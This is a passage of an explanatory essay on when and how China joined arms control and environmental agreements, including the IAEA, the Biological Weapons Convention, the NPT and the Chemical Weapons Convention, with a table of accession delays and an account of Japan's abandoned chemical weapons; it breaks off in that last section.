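# How China joined arms control and environmental agreements, and what that suggests about AI rules

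## What China joined, when, and in what form

The People's Republic of China belongs to most of the world's main agreements on arms control and on environmental problems such as ozone depletion and climate change. Arms control agreements ban or limit weapons, or restrict trade in the goods needed to make them. China stayed out of nearly all these arms control and environmental agreements until the early 1980s, and had publicly attacked some. It then joined one after another, though it has refused a few and has never ratified the nuclear test ban. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), a government policy paper, lists 26 arms control agreements that China has joined. Governments are now discussing international rules for artificial intelligence, and China's conduct in the older agreements is one of the few guides to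 how it might treat new ones.

### The legal terms

"Joined" can refer to several different acts. A state signs a treaty to formally approve its text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, a signatory promises to do nothing that would undermine the treaty's purpose, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organisation. The signatory becomes a party only when it ratifies the treaty, which usually requires the legislature's approval. It then deposits a document with the treaty's depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the official papers. Some agreements call ratification "acceptance".

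A state that never signed a treaty can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as signing and ratifying. Many arms control treaties close for signature on the day they enter into force, and after that accession is the only way to join. The Biological Weapons Convention closed for signature in March 1975. When China joined nine years later, the Standing Committee of its legislature made the decision, President Li Xiannian confirmed it, and the government deposited an instrument of accession. The word "acceded" beside China's name therefore usually means that China joined late.

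A state can also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of the treaty for that state alone. China, like several other countries, attached one to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to NTI, the ban would no longer bind China if its enemies or their allies broke it. A declaration is weaker because it records a state's opinion without changing its obligations. When China joined the Biological Weapons Convention, it declared that the treaty had "defects", including the lack of concrete verification measures.

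Export-control clubs are informal groups of supplier states that agree on a list of sensitive goods and on guidelines for selling them, then apply both through their own national laws. Members have no treaty to ratify. China could accede to the Biological Weapons Convention by its own decision, but a club admits a new member only if the existing members agree. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sell nuclear material and equipment, admitted China in 2004. The same year, China applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts exports of missiles and their parts, but did not get the necessary consensus. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and some other members objected to Chinese missile exports.

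A state can make an adherence pledge, a promise to follow a club's rules without joining it. China says it abides by the missile regime's guidelines. It also keeps a list of controlled chemicals consistent with that of the Australia Group, a club for controlling exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons, as NTI notes in its country profile, *China*. Such a pledge brings no inspections, so other governments can judge China's compliance only by what Chinese firms sell.

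### China before 1980

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Chinese government denounced it as a fraud meant to preserve the superpowers' nuclear monopoly, and demanded the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons instead. Much of the anger came from the timing, since the three signatories had been testing for years and could continue underground, while China was fourteen months away from its first explosion. In the 2025 paper, the government still gives breaking "the existing nuclear monopoly" as one of its reasons for building the bomb.

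For much of this period, two governments claimed to represent China. The Republic of China, which had retreated to Taiwan in 1949, held China's seat at the United Nations until October 1971, when the General Assembly gave it to the People's Republic. Old treaty lists therefore need careful reading. *China*, from the UN Regional Centre for Peace and Disarmament (UNRCPD), lists China as ratifying the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 18 May 1964, but that was Taipei's ratification, and Beijing has never joined. Taipei also ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1973, which Beijing called "illegal and null and void" when it acceded itself.

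The UN seat changed little at first. *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2008) includes only one new commitment between 1971 and 1980, a protocol to the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America. In it, the nuclear powers promise not to use such weapons against the countries of the zone. China had already made that promise to every state without nuclear weapons, so the protocol required no change in its policy. In 1980 China took a seat in the Geneva disarmament conference (now the Conference on Disarmament), the standing body in which states negotiate arms control treaties. From then on it could help write the treaties it would later have to decide whether to join.

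### The agreements and the delays

The entries below are in the order in which China joined. The delay is the number of calendar years from when an agreement opened to when China signed or entered it. For the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy, and for the clubs, the count starts in the year the body began work.

| Agreement | Opened | China signed or joined | Delay in years | Present status |
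|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, Protocol II | 1967 | 1973 | 6 | Party since 1974 |
| Convention on trade in endangered species (CITES) | 1973 | 1981 | 8 | Party |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1981 | 1981 | 0 | Party since 1982 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | 1983 | 24 | Party |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 1983 | 16 | Party |
| IAEA | 1957 | 1984 | 27 | Member |
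| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1984 | 12 | Party |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 1980 | 1989 | 9 | Party |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 1971 | 1991 | 20 | Party |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1987 | 1991 | 4 | Party |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | 1992 | 24 | Party, as a nuclear-weapon state |
| Framework Convention on Climate Change | 1992 | 1992 | 0 | Party since 1993 |
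| Convention on Biological Diversity | 1992 | 1992 | 0 | Party since 1993 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 1993 | 0 | Party since 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | 1996 | 0 | Signed only; treaty not in force |
| Zangger Committee (club, nuclear exports) | 1971 | 1997 | 26 | Member |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 1998 | 1998 | 0 | Party since 2002 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (club) | 1975 | 2004 | 29 | Member |
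| Convention against environmental modification as a weapon | 1977 | 2005 | 28 | Party |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 2016 | 2016 | 0 | Party since 2016 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 2013 | 2020 | 7 | Party |
| Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol | 2016 | 2021 | 5 | Party |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (club) | 1987 | – | – | Pledge only |
| Australia Group (club) | 1985 | – | – | Outside; similar chemical control list |
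| Wassenaar Arrangement (club, arms and dual-use goods) | 1996 | – | – | Outside |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | – | – | Outside |

The treaties' depositaries confirm the most important dates. For the biological weapons ban, the US government's status list, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* (2013), gives 10 April 1972 as the opening date and 15 November 1984 as the date of China's accession. The NPT opened on 1 July 1968, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026). Britain, one of the NPT's depositaries, told its Parliament that China became a party on 9 March 1992, in an answer printed in Hansard's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). The UN Treaty Collection's *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent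 la couche d'ozone* shows that the Montreal Protocol opened on 16 September 1987 and China joined on 14 June 1991. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened in Paris on 13 January 1993, and *la República Popular China*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), lists China as signing the same day. The years for the IAEA and the two nuclear clubs come from China's own Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025).

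China's own lists are less precise. The annex to the 2025 policy paper gives no dates, and it includes the test ban among the treaties that China "has joined". The UN Treaty Collection's entry, *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires*, records China's signature on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature, but no ratification. Elsewhere the same policy paper uses the more careful phrase "ratified or signed". A smaller mismatch concerns the date China acceded to the convention on protecting nuclear material, which is February 1989 in the Foreign Ministry's list and 10 January 1989 in UNRCPD's. The ministry probably gave the date the convention took effect for China, a month after China deposited its instrument of accession.

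### What the delays show

In the best-known cases, China joined newer agreements sooner after they were created. It took 27 years to join the IAEA, 24 to join the NPT, 12 to join the Biological Weapons Convention and 4 to join the Montreal Protocol, and it signed the chemical weapons and nuclear test bans on the day they opened for signature. Much of this decline comes from how the delays are calculated, so it does not by itself show that China became steadily less reluctant.

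Between June 1983 and November 1984, China joined the Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty, the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention, with delays of 24, 16, 27 and 12 years. These delays cover most of the range in the table, and they differ because the agreements were of different ages. Any country that became willing to join treaties around 1980 would have long delays for old agreements and short ones for new agreements, even if its willingness never changed again. Recent agreements also cannot have long delays yet (the Paris Agreement's could be ten years at most), and agreements that China has not joined, such as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, have no delay to measure.

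The early figures overstate the delay too. Taipei held China's place in the IAEA until 1971, so Beijing had no realistic way to join for about half of those 27 years. Counted from 1971, the IAEA delay falls to 13 years and the NPT delay to 21.

Signing the later treaties on their opening day makes China look quicker to join than it was, because signing does not make a state a party. China became a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four years and three months after the treaty opened, compared with three years and nine months for the Montreal Protocol. Measured by the date of legal commitment, the delay therefore stopped shrinking in 1991. Still, China was hardly late to the chemical weapons ban, since it ratified four days before the treaty entered into force and so became an original party. China signed the test ban on the first day in 1996, as did the other four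 nuclear-weapon states, but thirty years later it has still not ratified. The treaty cannot take effect until it does, because China is one of 44 named states whose ratification the text requires. *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, still lists it as "not in force". Among the major agreements, China moved fastest from signing to ratification with the Paris Agreement, which it signed on 22 April 2016 and ratified on 3 September, according to AMP EID's policy database *China*.

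Several cases do not fit a steady trend. China signed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps, within months of its opening in 1981, when China was still outside the NPT and the IAEA. China did not join the convention against using environmental modification as a weapon until 2005, a delay of 28 years and the longest for any treaty here. It took almost five years to accept the Kigali Amendment, which extends the Montreal Protocol to a group of powerful greenhouse gases. China deposited its acceptance on 17 June 2021, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

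Even with these corrections, there is still a break in the early 1980s. China usually stayed out of agreements before then. It caught up on older treaties over about a decade, and from 1992 it usually signed the largest new ones immediately. Since then the timing has varied by agreement, and each case needs its own explanation.

### How China describes its own role

The Chinese government has published three policy papers devoted to arms control, in 1995, 2005 and 2025. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry 2025) compares them. In 1995 the government called China a "reliable force for peace" and offered its own restraint as proof, describing its troop cuts and low military spending at length. In 2005 it presented China as a constructive supporter of international agreements, stressing that China had helped negotiate the main treaties and had carried them out. In 2025 it called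 China a "key promoter of international arms control" and added a chapter on "leading" security governance, which covered outer space, cyberspace and military AI.

Other passages hardly changed. In all three papers, the government promises never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep its arsenal at the minimum that national security requires. According to the Arms Control Association, estimates of that arsenal rose from 240 warheads in 2011 to 410 in early 2023, and NTI now puts it at about 600. The wording is therefore a poor guide to the size of China's nuclear forces. Mokry expects China to be more active in future negotiations while avoiding limits on its own forces.

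The 2025 paper also overstates China's early involvement. In it, the government writes that China "has actively participated in multilateral arms control" since regaining its UN seat in 1971, but its own Foreign Ministry's list includes only one protocol for the nine years that followed.

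## Early entries at low cost: the IAEA, the biological weapons ban and the NPT

China joined the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the NPT in 1992. None of these steps required it to scrap a weapon it admitted having or to open a military site to inspectors. Joining gave it easier access to foreign reactors and a recognised place among the nuclear powers. The more serious demands concerned what Chinese firms sold abroad, and China was slow to meet them.

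### The IAEA: foreign reactors and voluntary inspections

By the early 1980s China had exploded atomic and hydrogen bombs, but it had no nuclear power station. The government wanted electricity for the fast-growing coastal provinces, but Chinese engineers could not yet build large reactors. They designed a 300-megawatt reactor for Qinshan, south of Shanghai, but bought its pressure vessel from Japan. For Daya Bay, near Hong Kong, China ordered two French reactors, each about three times that size. Suppliers had to convince their own governments that the equipment would stay in civil use, which was harder when the buyer was not an IAEA member.

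Taiwan had not been an obstacle since December 1971, when the IAEA's board recognised Beijing as the only government entitled to represent China. The agency kept inspecting Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement with Taipei and Washington, and Beijing tolerated this.

IAEA membership committed China to little. Members pay dues and can receive technical help, but most inspections depend on separate agreements. On 24 September 1985, two months after signing a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, China told the agency's General Conference that it would place some civil installations under safeguards. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses that China did so voluntarily. The resulting agreement is dated 20 September 1988 and took effect a year later, according to the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988* (1989). The other four nuclear-weapon states already had similar agreements.

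Inspectors see much less in China than in a country without nuclear weapons. An NPT member without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that none of it has gone missing. In China, the government draws up a list of facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. The agency inspects only a few, because its budget is limited and catching a diversion matters less in a country that already has nuclear weapons.

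China has now put 30 facilities on the list, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). They include several kinds of reactor, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line. Foreign sales help explain some of the entries. Canada sold China its heavy-water power reactors and Russia sold it centrifuges for enriching uranium, both under IAEA safeguards. The types of facility the ministry names do not include plutonium separation plants. Inspectors can therefore confirm that the material at a particular site is still there, but they cannot work out how much material China has for weapons.

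The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. In most countries, it helps inspectors look for activities that the government has not declared. China signed its version in December 1998 and in March 2002 became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force. China is already known to have nuclear weapons, so its version deals mainly with its nuclear business with countries that have none. If China reports an export that the buyer has not declared, the IAEA has a reason to ask the buyer about it.

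China can later withhold what it offers voluntarily. For about two decades it reported its civil plutonium holdings to the IAEA each year, but it stopped after giving the figure for the end of 2016.

Joining the agency also did not quickly change what China sold. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's Progress on Proliferation* (2001) reports that China secretly promised in 1983 to supply Algeria with a research reactor. Outsiders discovered the reactor in 1991, and Algeria agreed to safeguards on it only in 1992. China also directly supported Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme during the 1980s. According to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*, some of what China did would have clearly violated the NPT if it had been a party. So for most of the decade, China had the benefits of IAEA membership while continuing this trade.

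### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention requires its parties to destroy any biological weapons they have. On joining, China declared that it had never produced or possessed such weapons and never would. In the same statement, reproduced in the British government file *Hong Kong localisation of laws regarding biological weapons* (1992), China recalled that it had been a victim of them. (The Japanese army's Unit 731 developed biological weapons in occupied Manchuria, and Japanese forces used them against Chinese towns.)

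In the rest of the statement, China criticized the treaty's "defects", including its lack of verification, its failure to explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, and its weak provisions on sanctions and complaints. These objections were reasonable, but the lack of verification also made the treaty easy to join, because China could accept the ban without letting inspectors into its laboratories.

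Little has changed since. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, a government that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, which has never used its power to investigate. China could veto an investigation of itself. The parties also exchange yearly declarations about such things as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but nobody is responsible for checking them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has submitted its declarations every year since 1988.

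American officials have long doubted China's account. The NTI's *China Biological Overview* quotes an official finding that China had run an offensive programme before joining the treaty and kept "some elements of an offensive BW capability" in violation of it. The finding named two institutes with possible links to that programme: a military one in Beijing, which China says does defensive research, and a vaccine producer in Lanzhou. The treaty permits both defensive research and vaccine production, so the existence of these institutes does not prove a violation.

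In its July 2010 compliance report (summarised in NTI 2021), the State Department no longer said that China had an offensive programme, only that it was probably doing work with both civil and military uses, which the treaty allows. The department still complained that China's declarations had neither described the programme it allegedly had before 1984 nor shown that it had destroyed any leftover weapons. By 2020 the department was again saying that Chinese research raised concerns about compliance. China says the earlier programme never existed, so it cannot document its end, and the United States has not published evidence that would settle whether it existed.

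China has responded partly by asking for the inspections that the treaty lacks. In its 2000 defence white paper, it called for "a necessary verification mechanism". The following year, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, and the negotiations collapsed. China could therefore keep supporting verification without having to show whether it would accept inspectors itself.

China has in turn accused the United States and its allies of giving no meaningful information about their own military biological work. It did so in a joint statement with Russia, posted on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which also urged them to resume talks on a binding protocol. Meier and Staack (2022), in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*, find China's behaviour inconsistent. China has helped to write widely supported guidelines on the conduct of scientists, but has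 also backed what they call "baseless accusations" by Russia about Western-funded laboratories in Ukraine. When Russia asked the Security Council to investigate those laboratories in November 2022, China cast the only other vote in favour.

### The NPT: what China had objected to

The NPT divides its members into two classes. States that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no date for it. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards.

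For more than twenty years China called the NPT discriminatory. Meier and Staack report that China argued the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to use the treaty to stop it and other countries from fully developing nuclear arsenals. In the 1960s China even openly supported the spread of nuclear weapons as a way of "breaking the hegemony of the superpowers".

China's objection made more sense as politics than as a complaint about its own treatment. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, well before the cut-off date, so the treaty would have placed it in the privileged class from the beginning. But China presented itself as a leader of the developing world, and a treaty largely written by the two superpowers was an obvious target. The two classes were still there when China joined in 1992, so it must have changed its mind for reasons outside the text.

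### From Tiananmen to accession

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds of people, and possibly many more, while clearing protesters from central Beijing around Tiananmen Square. Western governments and Japan suspended high-level visits, and Japan froze a large package of loans. In 1990, still partly isolated, China attended an NPT review conference for the first time, as an observer. Members hold these conferences every five years to assess how the treaty is working.

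On 3 June 1991 France, the only nuclear-weapon state besides China still outside the NPT, announced that it would join. On 10 August Premier Li Peng told Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided in principle to do the same. Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit Beijing since the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

Before it was legally bound by the NPT, China also promised to report its trade in nuclear material from then on, in a letter of 15 November reproduced in the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of exports and imports of nuclear material* (1991). The legislature approved accession at the end of December, and China became a party in March 1992. France, which had announced its intention to join before China did, acceded in August.

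### What China gained and gave up

China's main gain from joining the NPT was legal recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, a status that no new applicant can obtain, even by building nuclear weapons. The Chinese government values this status. In its 2025 policy paper, China's State Council Information Office describes the members of the "P5", a forum for talks among the nuclear-weapon states, as the five that the NPT recognises, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council.

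China now defends the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which it used to attack. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) calls on countries still outside the treaty to join "as non-nuclear-weapon States", which would require India, Pakistan and Israel to give up their weapons. Even so, China has not entirely dropped its older role. Meier and Staack note that its positions still range between those of the non-aligned countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons, and those of an established nuclear power.

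The NPT barely constrained China's own arsenal. It does not limit how many warheads a nuclear-weapon state may have or stop the state from testing or improving them. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, date the first verifiable multilateral cap on China's weapons to the test ban of 1996, four years after it joined the NPT. China's promise under the treaty to negotiate disarmament has not prevented its recent nuclear build-up.

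The obligations on exports were more substantial. China could no longer help a non-nuclear country to build a bomb, and it could sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to such countries only under safeguards. But the safeguards had to cover only what China supplied, so the buyer could have other nuclear plants that were not inspected. On the last day of 1991, between Li's announcement and accession, China signed a contract to build a power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, which had an uninspected weapons programme. The NPT allowed the sale because the reactor was under safeguards.

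Joining did not guarantee that Chinese firms would obey even these rules. In 1996 it emerged that one had sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. But after China joined the treaty in 1992, foreign governments could say that such sales broke its commitments, not just that they were unwise.

### Why 1991?

Gill and Medeiros argue that it was "no coincidence" that China joined during the diplomatic campaign it launched after Tiananmen and the end of the Cold War. China was trying to repair its image and play a bigger part in world politics and trade. Li's choice of audience supports their argument. China also had a financial motive. Japan was its largest aid donor, and in April 1991 Kaifu had announced that Japan would take account of a country's weapons programmes and arms exports when giving aid, so promising to join the NPT was an easy way to please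 him.

But Tiananmen cannot explain the whole change in policy. China had joined the IAEA, offered to accept safeguards and signed the safeguards agreement by September 1988, nine months before the killings. It also waited until more than two years after the killings to announce that it would join the NPT. If image had been the only motive, 1989 or 1990 would have been a better time, because China was more isolated then.

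France's decision explains the date better. Li made his announcement less than ten weeks after it. While France stayed out, China could present its absence as a position that another respectable power shared. Once France joined, China would be the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the treaty, alongside India, Pakistan and Israel. This was also a worry about image, but a more specific one that would have existed without Tiananmen. This explanation implies that China would have stayed out longer if France had. That is hard to test because the Chinese leadership has not published a record of its discussions.

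The 1995 deadline also mattered. The NPT's initial 25-year term ended that year, and only parties to the treaty could take part in the meeting to decide how long to extend it.

Another explanation is that China had become worried about its neighbours. In 1991 inspectors were uncovering Iraq's secret bomb programme, and American suspicions of North Korea were growing. A North Korean bomb might have led South Korea and Japan to build their own. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The breakup of the Soviet Union cannot explain China's August announcement, because it left nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan, on China's western border, only in December 1991.

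Security worries of this kind were probably real, but they explain only part of China's conduct. A government that mainly feared the spread of nuclear weapons is unlikely to have helped Pakistan build them. According to Meier and Staack, China saw Pakistan as a counterweight to India and was willing to accept one more nuclear neighbour for that reason. China could also have put pressure on North Korea without joining the NPT, although membership made it easier to ask others to obey the treaty.

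Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, argues more generally that China cooperates when its leaders believe the other nuclear powers are moving towards Chinese ideas about security, not because Chinese officials have learned to think like Americans. The timing partly fits her theory. On 31 July 1991, ten days before Li met Kaifu, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, the first treaty to cut their long-range nuclear forces. China had long said the superpowers should disarm first.

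Yet China did not respond to START by offering to limit its own forces. Gill and Medeiros point out that its conditions for joining disarmament talks had shifted. In the early 1980s China said it would consider taking part once the superpowers had cut their arsenals by half, but by 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" reductions, without giving a figure. If START encouraged China to do anything, it was to join a treaty that did not limit Chinese weapons.

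China probably joined mainly because it had little to lose, apart from some of its nuclear trade. France's decision made staying out more embarrassing, and China's desire to end its isolation made it more sensitive to embarrassment. Because China had so little to lose, these pressures were enough even though neither was especially strong.

### The 1995 extension

The conference to decide the treaty's future opened in New York in April 1995. Just before it, China repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. Unlike the other nuclear powers, it attached no conditions to this promise. It also promised to support Security Council action to help such countries if anyone else attacked or threatened them with nuclear weapons.

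China told the conference that it wanted the extension to go smoothly, but it left most of the lobbying to the United States. On 11 May the members extended the NPT indefinitely without a vote. According to Gill and Medeiros, the nuclear powers won the extension largely by promising to take disarmament seriously, including by completing a ban on nuclear tests. China exploded a nuclear device four days later, and Japan suspended part of its aid to China in protest.

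The NPT's indefinite extension benefited China because non-nuclear members could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. That threat had been one of their few ways to pressure the nuclear powers.

### The 2026 Review Conference

China was a much more prominent participant by the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026. Its working paper proposed a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The paper also asked the United States, without naming it, to withdraw the nuclear weapons it keeps in allied countries. It objected to AUKUS, under which Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, and called for closer supervision of Japan's nuclear material. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that China had complained about remarks from "a certain non-nuclear-weapon state" in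 favour of getting nuclear arms, which was probably another reference to Japan.

China offered much less on its own forces. It would support openness only if it was voluntary and did not harm national security. The United States criticised China's nuclear build-up and proposed arms control talks among several nuclear powers. Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, called this an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. "China has no interest in them," he said of such efforts (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

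The nuclear powers cooperated more in private. Flatoff and Kimball report that all five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft final document. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the United Nations' summary of the closing session, lists what was removed or weakened. China lost some language it had wanted, such as a reference to no first use. But the draft also lost its criticism of countries expanding their arsenals and its references to a pause in producing material for bombs. China had already resisted such a pause at the previous conference, in 2022.

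The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The main dispute was between the United States and Iran, over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. China did not cause the failure, but it helped to prevent a smaller agreement. On the last day the United States proposed separately adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process. Japan supported this, but China and Russia objected. China said that members should not pick out parts of a package. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the full draft would have introduced structured, in-person discussions of the reports that nuclear-weapon states submit about their own conduct. In those discussions, China would have had to answer questions about its build-up.

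None of this has weakened China's public support for the treaty. In October 2026 Sun told a UN committee that the NPT was the cornerstone of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA*, 2026). In the same speech he accused the United States of double standards and of repeatedly walking out of treaties.

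## The Chemical Weapons Convention and Japan's abandoned weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Unlike the biological weapons ban, it has inspectors, whom the OPCW sends to weapons depots, former weapons factories, and ordinary chemical plants that make or use substances on the treaty's lists. No earlier arms control treaty had opened so much private industry to foreign inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, including a military base. China disliked this power more than anything else in the treaty, but it signed on the first day.

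### What China wanted in Geneva

States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention at the Geneva disarmament conference. China supported a complete ban on chemical weapons throughout the talks, though it objected to particular clauses. Gill and Medeiros count the convention among three treaties that China had "lambasted for years" before signing, but that description suits the NPT better.

The United States had proposed in 1984 that inspectors should be able to go anywhere at very short notice, with no right of refusal. China argued that a hostile government could use such visits to look into military sites unrelated to chemical weapons. Along with several developing countries, it wanted the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to approve each request. But under the final text, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

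China got more of what it wanted on the question of what inspectors may see. By 1991 the United States and its allies also worried about protecting their own secrets, and the negotiators settled on "managed access". The inspected state can cover equipment, switch off computers and limit which rooms the inspectors enter. It can also keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection.

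China's second complaint was about the Australia Group's limits on chemical exports. China thought it unfair that a country could accept inspections and still face restrictions from other parties to the same treaty. The treaty forbids restrictions incompatible with its obligations, but the group's members maintain that theirs are compatible. They promised in 1992 to review their controls, and the group still exists. According to China's State Council Information Office, China and 14 other parties submitted a paper in 2023 asking for the removal of "excessive restrictions" on developing countries.

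Third, China demanded that states destroy any chemical weapons they had abandoned abroad. It had Japan in mind, and it got nearly everything it asked for on this point.

China attached a declaration covering all three points when it signed in January 1993, and confirmed the declaration when it ratified. Like China's declaration on the biological weapons ban, this one changed none of China's obligations.

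### The Yinhe

Six months after signing the convention, China had an unpleasant experience of inspection on American terms. In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, had left Dalian for Iran with thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride on board. Both have civil uses, but thiodiglycol can be turned into mustard gas in one step, and thionyl chloride can be used in making mustard gas or nerve agents. China investigated and denied that the chemicals were on board. American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, Gulf ports refused to receive it, and it waited in international waters for about three weeks.

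China eventually agreed to a search of the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials carried it out alongside a Chinese team, with American experts advising the Saudis. On 4 September all three sides signed a report finding that the two chemicals were not on board. China demanded an apology and compensation, but the United States refused, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

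China had settled its position on challenge inspections before the ship sailed, so the episode cannot explain it. But the incident gave Chinese officials a real case to cite, in which American intelligence agencies had made a specific, confident accusation that was wrong, and China had borne the burden of disproving it. Sha Zukang, who led the Chinese side of the search, later headed the Foreign Ministry's new arms control department, so the episode remained familiar to China's negotiators.

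Yet the Yinhe incident also gave China some reason to join the convention, if it expected more American accusations. The search took place outside any treaty because the convention was not yet in force. Under the convention, the OPCW would have chosen the inspectors, and its council could have considered making the accuser pay for an abusive request.

### Ratification in April 1997

The treaty was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997. China's legislature approved ratification on 30 December 1996, but the government did not deposit the document until 25 April, the same day the United States ratified. The US Senate had given its consent the day before, by 74 votes to 26.

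China had probably been waiting for the US Senate to vote. If the United States had stayed out, China would have opened its chemical industry to inspection while the country it most distrusted did not. But both governments also had a reason to ratify before the 29th, because states that did so could help elect the first Executive Council and have their nationals considered for the first inspectors' jobs. Their ratifying on the same date is therefore weaker evidence that China was waiting for the Americans than it first appears.

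China also had a commercial reason to join. Parties could no longer trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and from 2000 the ban extended to a second list that includes thiodiglycol. If China had stayed out, its fast-growing chemical industry would have lost customers and suppliers.

China gave up little military capability by ratifying the convention. As Gill and Medeiros note, this was the second time, after the test ban, that China accepted a verifiable multilateral cap on its own weapons. But the cap applied to weapons that China said it no longer had, and China had little need for them because it had nuclear missiles. The test ban, by contrast, affected weapons that China was still improving.

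### Declarations and inspections

China has admitted more about chemical weapons than it ever has about biological weapons. It declared no stockpile, but it acknowledged that it had once run a small chemical weapons programme, since dismantled, and declared former production facilities for the OPCW to inspect.

By the end of 2024 China had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants, according to the State Council Information Office. The total averages about 25 inspections a year. The office says China has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other party. The number of inspections reflects the size of China's chemical industry more than any special openness, since the OPCW decides how many plants to visit and China has a great many.

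Some of the other 193 visits were to sites where Japan is recovering and destroying its old weapons, and were not checks on China. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) records 14 such visits between the annual conferences of 2024 and 2025.

Routine inspections cover only what a government has declared. The US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, because of Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. The department has not requested a challenge inspection to check.

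### What Japan left behind

Japanese forces used chemical weapons in China from 1937 to 1945. *Social and Environmental Aspects of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (Deng and Evans, 1997) gives an estimate of 80,000 casualties, including 10,000 deaths. The Chinese government now puts the casualties at more than 200,000. As the war ended, Japanese units hid their unused chemical weapons. One unit threw drums of chemical agent off a railway bridge into the Nen River, and another buried more than 200 drums in pits.

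People in China kept finding the chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned. In 1987 workers at Fulaerji, in the north-east, tried to identify the liquid in a barrel by setting fire to it. It was mustard agent, and it injured more than 200 people. China says the weapons have killed or injured over 2,000 people since 1945.

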